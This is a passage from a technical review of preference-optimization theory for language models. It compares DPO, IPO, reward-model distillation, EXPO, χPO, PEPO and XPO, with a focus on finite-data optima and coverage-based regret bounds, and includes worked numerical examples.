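A correct ranking is also not enough for the optimal-policy formula, which depends on the size of each reward gap divided by β. In the example with log-odds of 1, the best fit shrinks the gap between *a* and *b* from 1 to 0.68. At β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of *a* over *b* by about 940 instead of about 22,000. If the reference policy makes *b* a thousand times as likely as *a*, the trained policy chooses *a* over *b* 49% of the time instead of 96%, even though the reward model ranks all three responses correctly.

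## Does a unique global optimum survive finite data?

If everyone prefers *a* to *b*, the Bradley–Terry model can match that 100% only with an infinite reward gap. The reward gap determines how far training moves the odds between two responses, so the optimal policy never produces *b* at any β, even one so large that the KL penalty should keep the policy close to the reference policy. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, raised this problem and proposed IPO, a loss with a unique, finite optimum. Their theorem is correct, but it assumes that the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce. No finite dataset of text comes close to that, and without full coverage IPO has infinitely many optima.

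### Why the penalty stops working

A single vote is always unanimous, and more votes may not help much. If 80% of people prefer *a*, three independent votes will all go to *a* 51% of the time. When the votes on a pair are unanimous, DPO keeps widening the gap in log-ratios. Raising β achieves the same loss with a smaller gap, but no finite gap minimizes the loss.

RLHF has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues argue that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits and outputs a finite reward gap where the best fit would be infinite. The KL penalty can work normally when the gap is finite. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, so it lacks this accidental protection.

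### The IPO loss

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective, which they call ΨPO:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution from which responses are drawn for labelling, $p$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Choosing the log-odds, $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, gives the RLHF and DPO optimum when the Bradley–Terry model holds. But log-odds have no upper limit, and raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% increases $\Psi(p)$ about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

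IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. The reward for a response is then its Borda score $B(x,y)$ against responses drawn from $\mu$. The optimum has the familiar form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{B(x,y)/\beta}$$

This doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model. Because Borda scores lie between 0 and 1, the optimum can't multiply the odds between two responses by more than $e^{1/\beta}$.

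Suppose *a* and *b* are the only responses, labelers see them equally often, and *a* always wins. If a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the Borda scores of *a* and *b* are ¾ and ¼. When the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, IPO's optimum gives *a* a probability of 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO's optimum gives it 100% at all three values of β.

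To train on recorded votes, Azar and colleagues count each comparison twice. With the winner listed first, the target for the difference in log-ratios is $1/\beta$, and with the loser first it is 0. The best compromise is halfway between, which gives the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

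They prove that if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from $\mu$, minimising this loss with unlimited votes is the same as fitting differences in log-ratios to differences in $B/\beta$. Unlike DPO's loss, this loss rises again if the difference in log-ratios gets too large.

### The uniqueness theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 in the paper assumes that $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have the same support, meaning they can produce exactly the same responses. Among policies with that support, $\pi^*$ is the only local or global minimum of the population IPO loss.

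The proof is short. At $\pi^*$, every difference in log-ratios equals its target, so the squared error against the Borda differences is zero and $\pi^*$ is a minimum. To show that there is no other, give each response its own logit $s(y)$, an unrestricted number that a softmax turns into a probability. The normalising constant cancels from differences of log-probabilities, so the loss is a quadratic function of the logits, with leading part

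$$\sum_{y,y'} \mu(y)\,\mu(y')\,\big(s(y) - s(y')\big)^2$$

A sum of squares is convex, so every local minimum is global. The sum is flat in only one direction, adding the same number to every logit, which leaves the policy unchanged. So only one policy can minimize the sum.

The last step requires $\mu(y)$ to be positive for every response. If $\mu$ never produces a response, that response's logit drops out of the sum and can take any value. Azar and colleagues show this in their appendix with an example of three responses, where labelers see only two, and they add the assumption about support to exclude it. But a real training run minimises the loss over recorded pairs, so the logit of every response missing from the dataset drops out in the same way.

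### Four responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, the reference policy gives each 25%, and the dataset has one vote for *a* over *b*. At β = 0.5, the IPO loss is zero whenever *a* is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as *b*.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | IPO loss | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36.6% | 13.4% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2.7% | 1% | 1% | 95.3% | 0 | 0.47 |
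| 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% | infinite | 0 |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 99% | infinite | 0 |

The first two policies both achieve the lowest possible IPO loss, although the second nearly always produces a response that nobody has judged. The last two both achieve the lowest possible DPO loss. A KL penalty on the whole policy would be much smaller for the first policy than for the second, and much smaller for the third than for the fourth. Neither loss contains this penalty, because the derivations convert it into log-ratios, and the log-ratios of *c* and *d* don't appear in either loss.

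Fixing the relative probabilities of $n$ responses to one prompt takes at least $n - 1$ comparisons. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single prompt has 2.5 billion possible two-token responses, while the Jais 2 team had about 200,000 preference pairs for all its prompts.

### When a finite optimum exists

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, derive DPO's optima for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair. They assume a separate parameter for each response. Each pair's gap can then grow without affecting any other pair, so minimising the loss drives every gap to infinity, at any β. They prove as a corollary that a policy minimises the loss if and only if it gives zero probability to every rejected response and nonzero probability to every preferred one. The nonzero probabilities can be arbitrarily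 small, so the optima include policies that almost never produce any response in the training data.

Statisticians have known a more general version since 1957. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe the condition, due to Ford, in terms of sports teams. Finite estimates exist for all the teams if and only if they can't be split into two groups where one group won every game between the groups. You can check this by drawing an arrow from each team to every team it has beaten. The condition holds when you can follow arrows from any team to any other. If arrows lead from one team to another but not back, the first team's fitted probability of beating the second is 100%. If there is no path either way, that probability is arbitrary.

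The same condition decides whether DPO has a finite optimum when every response has its own logit. IPO has a weaker condition, which is that the comparisons link all the responses together, regardless of which response won each one. This follows from replacing $\mu$ with the recorded pairs in the uniqueness proof. Here is how the two conditions apply to four responses.

| Votes | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
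| *a* beats *b* | *b* goes to 0%; *c* and *d* are free | Odds of *a* to *b* fixed; *c* and *d* are free |
| *a* beats *b*, *c* beats *d* | *b* and *d* go to 0%; split between *a* and *c* is free | Odds within each pair fixed; split between pairs is free |
| *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* | *a* goes to 100% | Unique optimum |
| The same three, and *d* beats *a* | Unique optimum, equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Unique optimum, equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |

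DPO has a finite optimum only in the last row, where the votes contradict one another. One labeler's ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but the top response never loses, so even this unusually rich data fails Ford's condition. Azar and colleagues also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not the Bradley–Terry model holds, but their proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimiser, and it has none on such a ranking.

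A unique optimum can still be wrong. Given the votes *a* over *b* and *b* over *c*, again at β = 0.5, IPO multiplies the reference odds of *a* over *c* by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Adding a vote for *a* over *c*, which only confirms the order, lowers the factor to $e^{4/3} \approx 3.8$. Fisch and colleagues count this drop as a flaw of IPO, but the Borda formula gives the lower figure when all pairs are equally common. The two-vote dataset gives the wrong answer because it isn't the random sample of pairs from $\mu$ that the derivation of the loss requires.

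### Tests of IPO on small problems

Azar and colleagues tested IPO on problems with only a few possible responses and no language model. In one test, each pair of three responses was compared once, and the results formed a consistent ranking. DPO gave the top response all the probability at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

In a larger test, people were indifferent among 1,000 responses, so the right policy was uniform, like the reference. Trained on 1,000 random comparisons, neither method found this policy at small β. IPO approached it as β grew, but DPO did not. We expect about 135 responses to appear in none of the comparisons, so IPO's minimizer wasn't unique here either. But IPO starts training from the reference policy, and its loss has no gradient for the logits of unseen responses. Those logits therefore kept their initial values,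 which happened to be right because the reference was uniform.

Another result is harder to attribute to the objective. With four responses and partly cyclic preferences, Azar and colleagues report that at β = 0.1 IPO favoured a response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favoured one that beats one rival 99% of the time and loses to the other two 75% of the time. But if all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry rewards also rank responses by their Borda scores, which are 0.69 for IPO's favourite and 0.50 for DPO's. With a uniform reference policy, DPO's exact optimum therefore favours the same response as IPO's, so the difference must come from sampling or incomplete optimization.

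### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to bring back the reward model that DPO removed. They first fit an explicit reward $r$, then train the policy so that its log-ratios match the reward gaps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\left[\Big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_1) + \beta\log\rho_\theta(x,y_2)\Big)^2\right]$$

A trained reward model outputs finite numbers, so the targets are finite. The method needs no votes at this stage, so a developer could sample as many new pairs as the budget allows and score them with the reward model. That would reduce the number of free responses, but the proof that the method recovers the RLHF optimum still requires pairs covering every possible response. The natural choice, according to the paper, is to reuse the preference pairs, which leaves *c* and *d* in the four-response example as free as before.

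They also tried a "pessimistic" version that adds a multiple of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to the loss. This term reverses the usual direction of the KL divergence, so it averages over responses from the reference and is infinite if the policy gives any of them zero probability. In the four-response example, it would hold *c* and *d* at 25% each.

The main experiment used Reddit summaries and a small PaLM 2 model. Fisch and colleagues relabelled the data with an "oracle" reward model, which also served as the judge. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. The oracle preferred longer summaries, so the sets in which shorter ones usually won were misleading. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every distillation method beat both DPO and IPO. The best method usually used an ensemble of five reward models,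 each trained on a subset with a different length bias.

On the Anthropic Helpfulness data, with no bias added, the differences nearly vanished. An automated judge preferred the ensemble-trained model to the SFT model 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons, distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO at 48.2% each.

These results support distillation more than they support the theory of degenerate optima. Adding the pessimistic KL term to ordinary DPO also gives each gap a finite optimum, but Fisch and colleagues found no benefit from this relative to distillation. The improvement seems to have come from a reward model that generalises well from misleading data. The ensemble also benefited because the researchers knew that the bias concerned length, which a developer may not know in advance.

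### Two requirements that DPO and IPO cannot meet

Even unlimited data doesn't guarantee that the unique optimum is desirable. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proposes two requirements for a preference loss and proves that a broad family of losses fails both. The family consists of quasiconvex losses that compare a function of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the winning response with the same function for the losing one, and it includes DPO, IPO and several others. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) develops the same theorems further.

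Both requirements refer to an ideal policy $v$ that matches the votes. If 60% of people prefer *a* to *b*, then $v$ produces *a* in 60% of the cases where it produces either *a* or *b*.

The first requirement, preservation, concerns a reference policy that already equals $v$ for some prompts but not for others. A good loss should bring the policy closer to $v$ on the second group and leave it unchanged on the first. The theorem states that, under mild assumptions about the labelled responses, any loss in the family that improves the policy on the second group also moves it away from $v$ on the first.

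This happens with DPO because it applies people's preferences to a policy that already reflects them. Its optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, v^{1/\beta}$, which becomes $v^{1+1/\beta}$ when the reference equals $v$. If $v$ gives three responses 60%, 30% and 10%, then at β = 1 DPO's optimum gives them 78%, 20% and 2%. A larger β reduces the damage but also the improvement elsewhere. The assumptions must exclude some cases, since DPO preserves a uniform reference if people are indifferent among all the responses.

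The second requirement is interpolation, meaning that the optimum should move from $v$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the penalty grows from its lowest value to its highest. With DPO and IPO, the optimum moves to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at the highest penalty, but at the lowest it puts all probability on the single most popular response. By the theorem, no loss in the family has an optimum that reaches $v$ at the lowest penalty. When each pair has one vote, DPO lacks even the weaker kind of interpolation, because its optima don't depend on the reference. IPO still has it, but with real data only for the pairs that someone compared.

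How much these theorems matter depends on whether $v$ is a good target. Matching the votes makes more sense for questions of taste than for factual ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of the second requirement may depend on the application. These objections, like Ethayarajh and colleagues' point about minority answers, are to maximising reward with a KL penalty, so they apply to RLHF too.

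### Explicit preference optimization

The remedy drops the link to RLHF and simply adds two terms together. The 2024 paper calls the loss TYPO, and the 2025 paper uses it as one of two versions of EXPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

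The first term is the reference-free loss that Liu and colleagues derived, with β = 1, and $v$ minimises it. The second is Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic term, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ minimises it. Where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already equals $v$, the same policy minimises both terms and stays unchanged, so the loss meets the first requirement. It meets the second requirement because λ sets the balance between the two terms.

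This loss also has a unique optimum on finite comparisons, as long as the KL term is exact. In the four-response example with λ = 1, the only minimizer assigns 42% to *a*, 8% to *b*, and 25% each to *c* and *d*. But no one can compute the KL term exactly for text. In the 2024 experiments, Hu and colleagues estimated it from one sampled response per prompt. If that sample is *c*, the loss is lowest when the policy assigns nearly 100% to *c*, so the finite-data problem returns.

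The second version of EXPO resembles IPO. It trains the policy's probability of *a* against *b* toward a weighted average of the reference's probability and the recorded vote. This meets both requirements with unlimited data, but, like IPO, it constrains only the responses that labelers compared.

In the small experiments, the methods behaved as the theorems predict. With $v$ at 60%, 30% and 10% and a tiny penalty, Hu and colleagues' EXPO policy converged to $v$, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the first response. In a test with one good prompt and one bad one, only EXPO improved performance on the bad prompt while preserving it on the good one. Hu and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones, and both versions of EXPO had higher win rates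 than DPO and IPO. The 2024 version of this test is a weak comparison because it ran each method with a single penalty setting, and the same value has different effects in different losses.

### Shared parameters and early stopping

A defender of DPO or IPO could reply that real networks share parameters across responses, so comparing *a* with *b* does affect *c* and *d*. If the logits were a linear function of 4,096 features, 200,000 varied pairs could easily be enough to determine every weight under IPO's loss. Developers also start training from the reference policy and stop early, which favours solutions near that policy. Even with separate logits, gradient descent on the IPO loss from the uniform start would converge to 38.7% for *a*, 14.3% for *b* and 23.5% each for *c* and *d*, far from the policy that produces *d* 95% of the time.

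This explains well why trained models don't usually collapse, but it isn't part of the uniqueness theorem. The proof gives every response its own logit and describes the shape of the loss, which doesn't depend on the starting point. With shared parameters, the loss is generally not convex in the network's weights, and $\pi^*$ may not be realizable. With early stopping, the learning rate and the number of steps help determine the final policy. From the same uniform start, DPO moves the probability of *a* toward 100%, and its final value depends on when the developer stops training. How close real training runs come to any minimizer is a separate empirical question.

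Like limited capacity, early stopping weakens the link to RLHF. Hu and colleagues prove that the two methods' optima can differ when either one constrains the policy. They tested this in a case with three responses by adding the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and moved steadily apart as it grew.

Shared parameters do not always select a good policy either. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, in which a response's probability depends only on how often each word appears. Suppose we train it with DPO to prefer "the answer is Canberra" to "the answer is Sydney". The shared words cancel, so training only raises the weight of "Canberra" and lowers that of "Sydney". With enough training, nearly all of the model's four-word responses are "Canberra Canberra Canberra Canberra". The probability of the preferred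 sentence approaches zero while the loss keeps falling.

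## What must the data contain for the regret guarantees to hold?

Regret is how much less reward a trained policy earns than a better one. Some papers subtract the KL penalty from both policies' rewards. More comparisons should reduce regret, but comparing *a* with *b* doesn't constrain the probabilities of *c* and *d*, as the four-response example showed. Every regret bound therefore requires the assumption that the data includes the responses that matter, which is expressed by a number called a coverage coefficient.

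### Coverage coefficients

Suppose a reward model is wrong by one point on a response that makes up 1% of the data, and exactly right on everything else. Its average error on the data is 0.01. For a policy that always produces that response, the average error is 1, which is a hundred times larger. The factor of 100 is the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the data's. The simplest coverage coefficient is the largest such ratio for a good policy $\pi^*$:

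$$C_\infty = \max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}$$

$\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that the labelled responses come from. The coefficient is 1 if the good policy has the same distribution as $\pi_{\text{data}}$, and infinite if the good policy produces a response that $\pi_{\text{data}}$ never does.

These ratios multiply across tokens. If $\pi^*$ makes each token of a 100-token response only 1.1 times as likely as $\pi_{\text{data}}$ does, the ratio for the whole response is $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$. For 500 tokens, it is about $5 \times 10^{20}$.

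A milder coefficient averages the ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the data, its average error on the policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi}}\,\varepsilon$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Single-policy coverage requires the coefficient to be small for one good policy, while all-policy coverage requires it to be small for every policy that training might return, including terrible ones. The stronger condition matters because training favors responses with high estimated rewards, and some of those estimates are high only by mistake. Favoring responses because of these errors is called over-optimization. A method can avoid it without all-policy coverage if it discounts high reward estimates where data is scarce, which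 reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism.

### Why DPO needs broad coverage

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) assume the data comes from the reference policy. They prove that DPO's regret is at most proportional to $C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio for any policy and ε is the mean squared error of DPO's implied reward on the reference's responses.

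The bound for RLHF has the same form, but its coefficient covers only policies within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference, where $R'$ is the largest absolute reward that the reward model can output. The RLHF policy can't be further away, because the KL penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. This condition is stronger than coverage of the optimal policy alone, which is how Raheja and Pochhi's survey describes it. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF.

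They also prove that DPO can fail completely without all-policy coverage. Suppose the reference gives two responses 50% each and never produces a third, and all three are equally good. At β = 0.1, a policy whose implied rewards for the first two responses are both 0.01 too low gives them about 45% each and the third response the remaining 9.5%. The DPO loss doesn't change, because the two errors cancel, but the KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

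A real language model gives every response some probability, so this infinite penalty can't occur. If the reference gave the third response a probability of $10^{-30}$, the penalty would be 0.63. That is still a large loss if rewards range from 0 to 1, but RLHF's guarantee may not be much better. With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (about 500 million) times as likely as the reference does.

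Their remedy, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), samples unlabeled responses from the policy during training and uses them to add an explicit KL penalty to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate as judged by GPT-4 from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model, as the theory predicts. When they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO scored 30.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 28.4.

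### Single-policy coverage with χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to provide pessimism. It grows with the logarithm of the ratio $\rho = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whereas the possible damage from reward errors grows with the average of ρ itself. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty on that average, which is a form of the χ² divergence. In the DPO loss, this means replacing $\log\rho$ with $\rho + \log\rho$:

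$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_w) + \log\rho_\theta(x,y_w)\big] - \beta\big[\rho_\theta(x,y_l) + \log\rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

The full χPO method also caps the difference inside σ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy does, compared with up to 8.8 times for χPO's.

They illustrate the benefit with four responses. A safe response has a reward of 0.5, and a common bad one has a reward of 0. Of two rare responses, A and B, one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. Suppose the reference produces each rare response 0.5% of the time and the dataset has 100 comparisons. About 13% of such datasets contain neither A nor B, so their votes can't show which is better. The table shows what happens if A is the good one but the fitted reward is higher for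 B.

| Policy | Safe | A | B | Common bad | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 40% | 0.003% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.22 (its best) | 83% | 0.1% | 8% | 8% | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 93% | 0.04% | 3% | 4% | 0.47 |

No method could reliably find A from this data, but a good one should at least come close to the safe response's 0.5. A higher β recovers much of DPO's performance here, but Huang and colleagues show that its remaining regret shrinks far more slowly than χPO's as the dataset grows. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, as Fisch and colleagues' pessimistic method does, fails on a similar example.

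Their main theorem states that with $n$ comparisons and rewards between 0 and $R$, the regret against any policy $\pi^*$ is, up to a constant, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can express, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and $V$ limits the implied reward gaps. The theorem removes the all-policy condition but keeps the Bradley–Terry model. It also requires that the model can express χPO's optimum, that the data comes from the reference policy, and that β depends on $C^{\pi^*}$. The χPO paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. A β chosen without knowing $C^{\pi^*}$ gives a bound proportional to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of its square root. The paper also proves that without the Bradley–Terry model, no algorithm can guarantee success from single-policy coverage alone.

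They tested χPO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and three seeds per setting, using GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, a standard DPO setup, the two methods tie. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates long training and a low β. Some of that advantage is built into the comparison, because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's, so the same β restrains it more. A developer who already tunes β and stops early would gain little from χPO in this test.

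### When the source of the data is unknown

UltraFeedback includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available to outsiders, and χPO's guarantee doesn't cover such data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method whose guarantee does. PEPO splits the dataset into several parts and trains a separate small adapter on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three models give a response 30%, 25% and 2%, PEPO starts from 2%. It thus treats disagreement between the models as a sign that the data contains little information about a response.

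The proof requires only single-policy coverage and no knowledge of $\pi_{\text{data}}$, but it applies only to tabular policies. Its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, about $10^{470}$ for 100 tokens. The theorem also requires more than 7,500 models at that length, but the main experimental results used two or three.

Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion, and report that PEPO improved on DPO at both scales. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes over the data and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. The next table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, with each method at its best point in training.

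| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These leads are larger than the standard errors of about 1.5 points. However, PEPO runs several models to generate each response, and combining models can help for reasons unrelated to pessimism. The main experiments also combined the models one token at a time, which is faster than the proof's exact procedure but only approximates it.

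### The curvature of the loss

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) analyses DPO, IPO and several related methods together, and bounds the KL divergence between a benchmark policy and the trained one. The bound gets worse as coverage worsens or as the curvature of the loss falls. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the policy moves away from the best fit. With low curvature, a policy can have nearly the lowest loss and still be far from the benchmark.

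IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens out for large reward gaps. At a gap of 5, where 99.3% of people prefer one response, the logistic loss has about 1/38 of its curvature at a tie. This flatness also makes large gaps hard to estimate from votes, which is why factors such as $e^{2R}$ appear in the other bounds.

IPO's tighter bound doesn't show that its policy is better, because the two bounds measure distance to different benchmarks. DPO's benchmark is the policy that matches the log-odds of people's preferences, and IPO's is one that matches the preference shares themselves. In a small summarization experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss outperformed the logistic loss, and that removing the reference policy made results slightly but consistently worse. Both findings agree with their theory, though the different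 benchmarks could also explain the first. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts a squared loss into χPO for another purpose, to obtain guarantees when some labels are corrupted or altered to protect privacy.

### Coverage of features instead of responses

Agarwal and colleagues use a coverage condition that is weaker than a limit on probability ratios. It compares reward errors on the benchmark policy's responses with reward errors on the data. If the reward depends on a few features, the data only has to vary along those features and can omit the best response.

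In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses start out equally likely, and the model's features place the second exactly halfway between the first and the third. The data compares only the first two. If 73% of people prefer the second, DPO at β = 1 ends with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data have become less likely because DPO has extrapolated to the third, which no one judged. This is a good result if the third response really is the best. In the four-response example above, DPO at β = 0.1 also reduced the probability of every response in the data, but it shifted that probability to a bad response. A drop in the probability of preferred responses therefore doesn't show whether the extrapolation is correct.

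### The exploration bonus in XPO

Online DPO can collect the missing data, because it gets labels for the current policy's own responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can take exponentially long. Their example has just two responses, and the reference almost never produces the better one. With constant probability, the policy's regret stays at 1/8 or more for at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one comparison each.

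This obstacle lasts about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only six at β = 0.05. The theorem doesn't apply at the common setting of β = 0.1.

Their method, XPO, pairs each response from the current policy with one from the reference, $\tilde y_i$, and minimises the DPO loss (summed over pairs) plus an exploration bonus:

$$\sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{(i)} + \alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

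The bonus encourages exploration by lowering the probability of typical reference responses. At the optimum, $\beta\log\rho(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\log Z(x)$, so lowering $\rho$ for a response whose reward is known means raising $Z(x)$, which amounts to assuming that better responses exist. The policy then tries other responses, and the new labels correct it if the assumption was wrong. The supervised fine-tuning term in pessimistic versions of DPO is the same term with the opposite sign.

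XPO's regret bound depends on coverability instead of the reference policy's coverage. Coverability is the coverage coefficient of the best possible data distribution. With two possible responses, it is at most 2, because a distribution that gives each response probability 1/2 covers both. For an unrestricted policy over text, it equals the number of possible responses, so the bound is useful only if the model class is much more restricted.

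Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a large batch of pairs in each round. XPO scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. They caution that a different random seed can change these scores by 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be noise.

### How on-policy data improves its own coverage

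*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that online DPO can do well without a bonus. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better. The next batch is then more informative, and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. To reach an error of ε, online DPO needs roughly $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons, while any method limited to the starting policy's responses needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Ignoring constants, with $C = 13{,}800$ and ε = 0.01, that is 64,000 comparisons instead of 138 million. The advantage can't hold at every accuracy, because noisy votes require on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons even with ideal coverage.

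This is compatible with the slow case that Xie and colleagues describe. The first batch must contain roughly $C$ comparisons for the rare good responses to appear, and exploration matters when a developer can't collect that many. The proof also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy that is linear in known features, and new labels that follow the true preferences. In experiments on language models, Kim and colleagues found that on-policy DPO outperformed the offline version and improved steadily from round to round.

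### What the bounds imply for a real model

Song and colleagues measured KL divergences, which give a lower bound on the coverage coefficient. KL is the average log-ratio, so the largest ratio and the average ratio are both at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. Their smaller DPO model had a KL divergence of 44.9, so its coefficient relative to the reference is at least $3 \times 10^{19}$. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so this model made its chosen tokens at least 2.3 times as likely as the reference did, on a geometric average. HyPO's coefficient is at least $6 \times 10^{11}$.

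An all-policy coefficient is at least as large as the coefficient for any policy that training returned. Ignoring constants, the DPO bound would then guarantee regret below 0.1 only if the reward error were below about $3 \times 10^{-21}$, which no dataset could achieve.

A good policy might be much closer to the reference, which would tighten the single-policy bounds. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $V = 2$, and the model has a billion 16-bit parameters. Again ignoring constants, χPO's bound with a coefficient of 13,800 requires about $3 \times 10^{18}$ comparisons to guarantee a regret of 0.1. Even with perfect coverage it requires $2 \times 10^{14}$, about a billion times as many as the Jais 2 team had. Counting every possible setting of the weights greatly overstates how flexible fine-tuning is, but even a model with only 4,096 adjustable weights would need a billion comparisons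 with perfect coverage.

These bounds are therefore far too loose for a developer to use in deciding how much data to collect. Their qualitative predictions have been more accurate, since DPO did deteriorate with long training and a low β, and explicit penalties did reduce the damage. Measuring coverage in terms of a model's features may give more realistic numbers. If rewards are linear in those features, the coverage coefficient is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how the features vary in the good policy's responses and in the data. The good policy is unknown, but a developer could estimate the coefficient by using a stronger model's responses instead.

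## What do the self-play and game-theoretic theorems guarantee?

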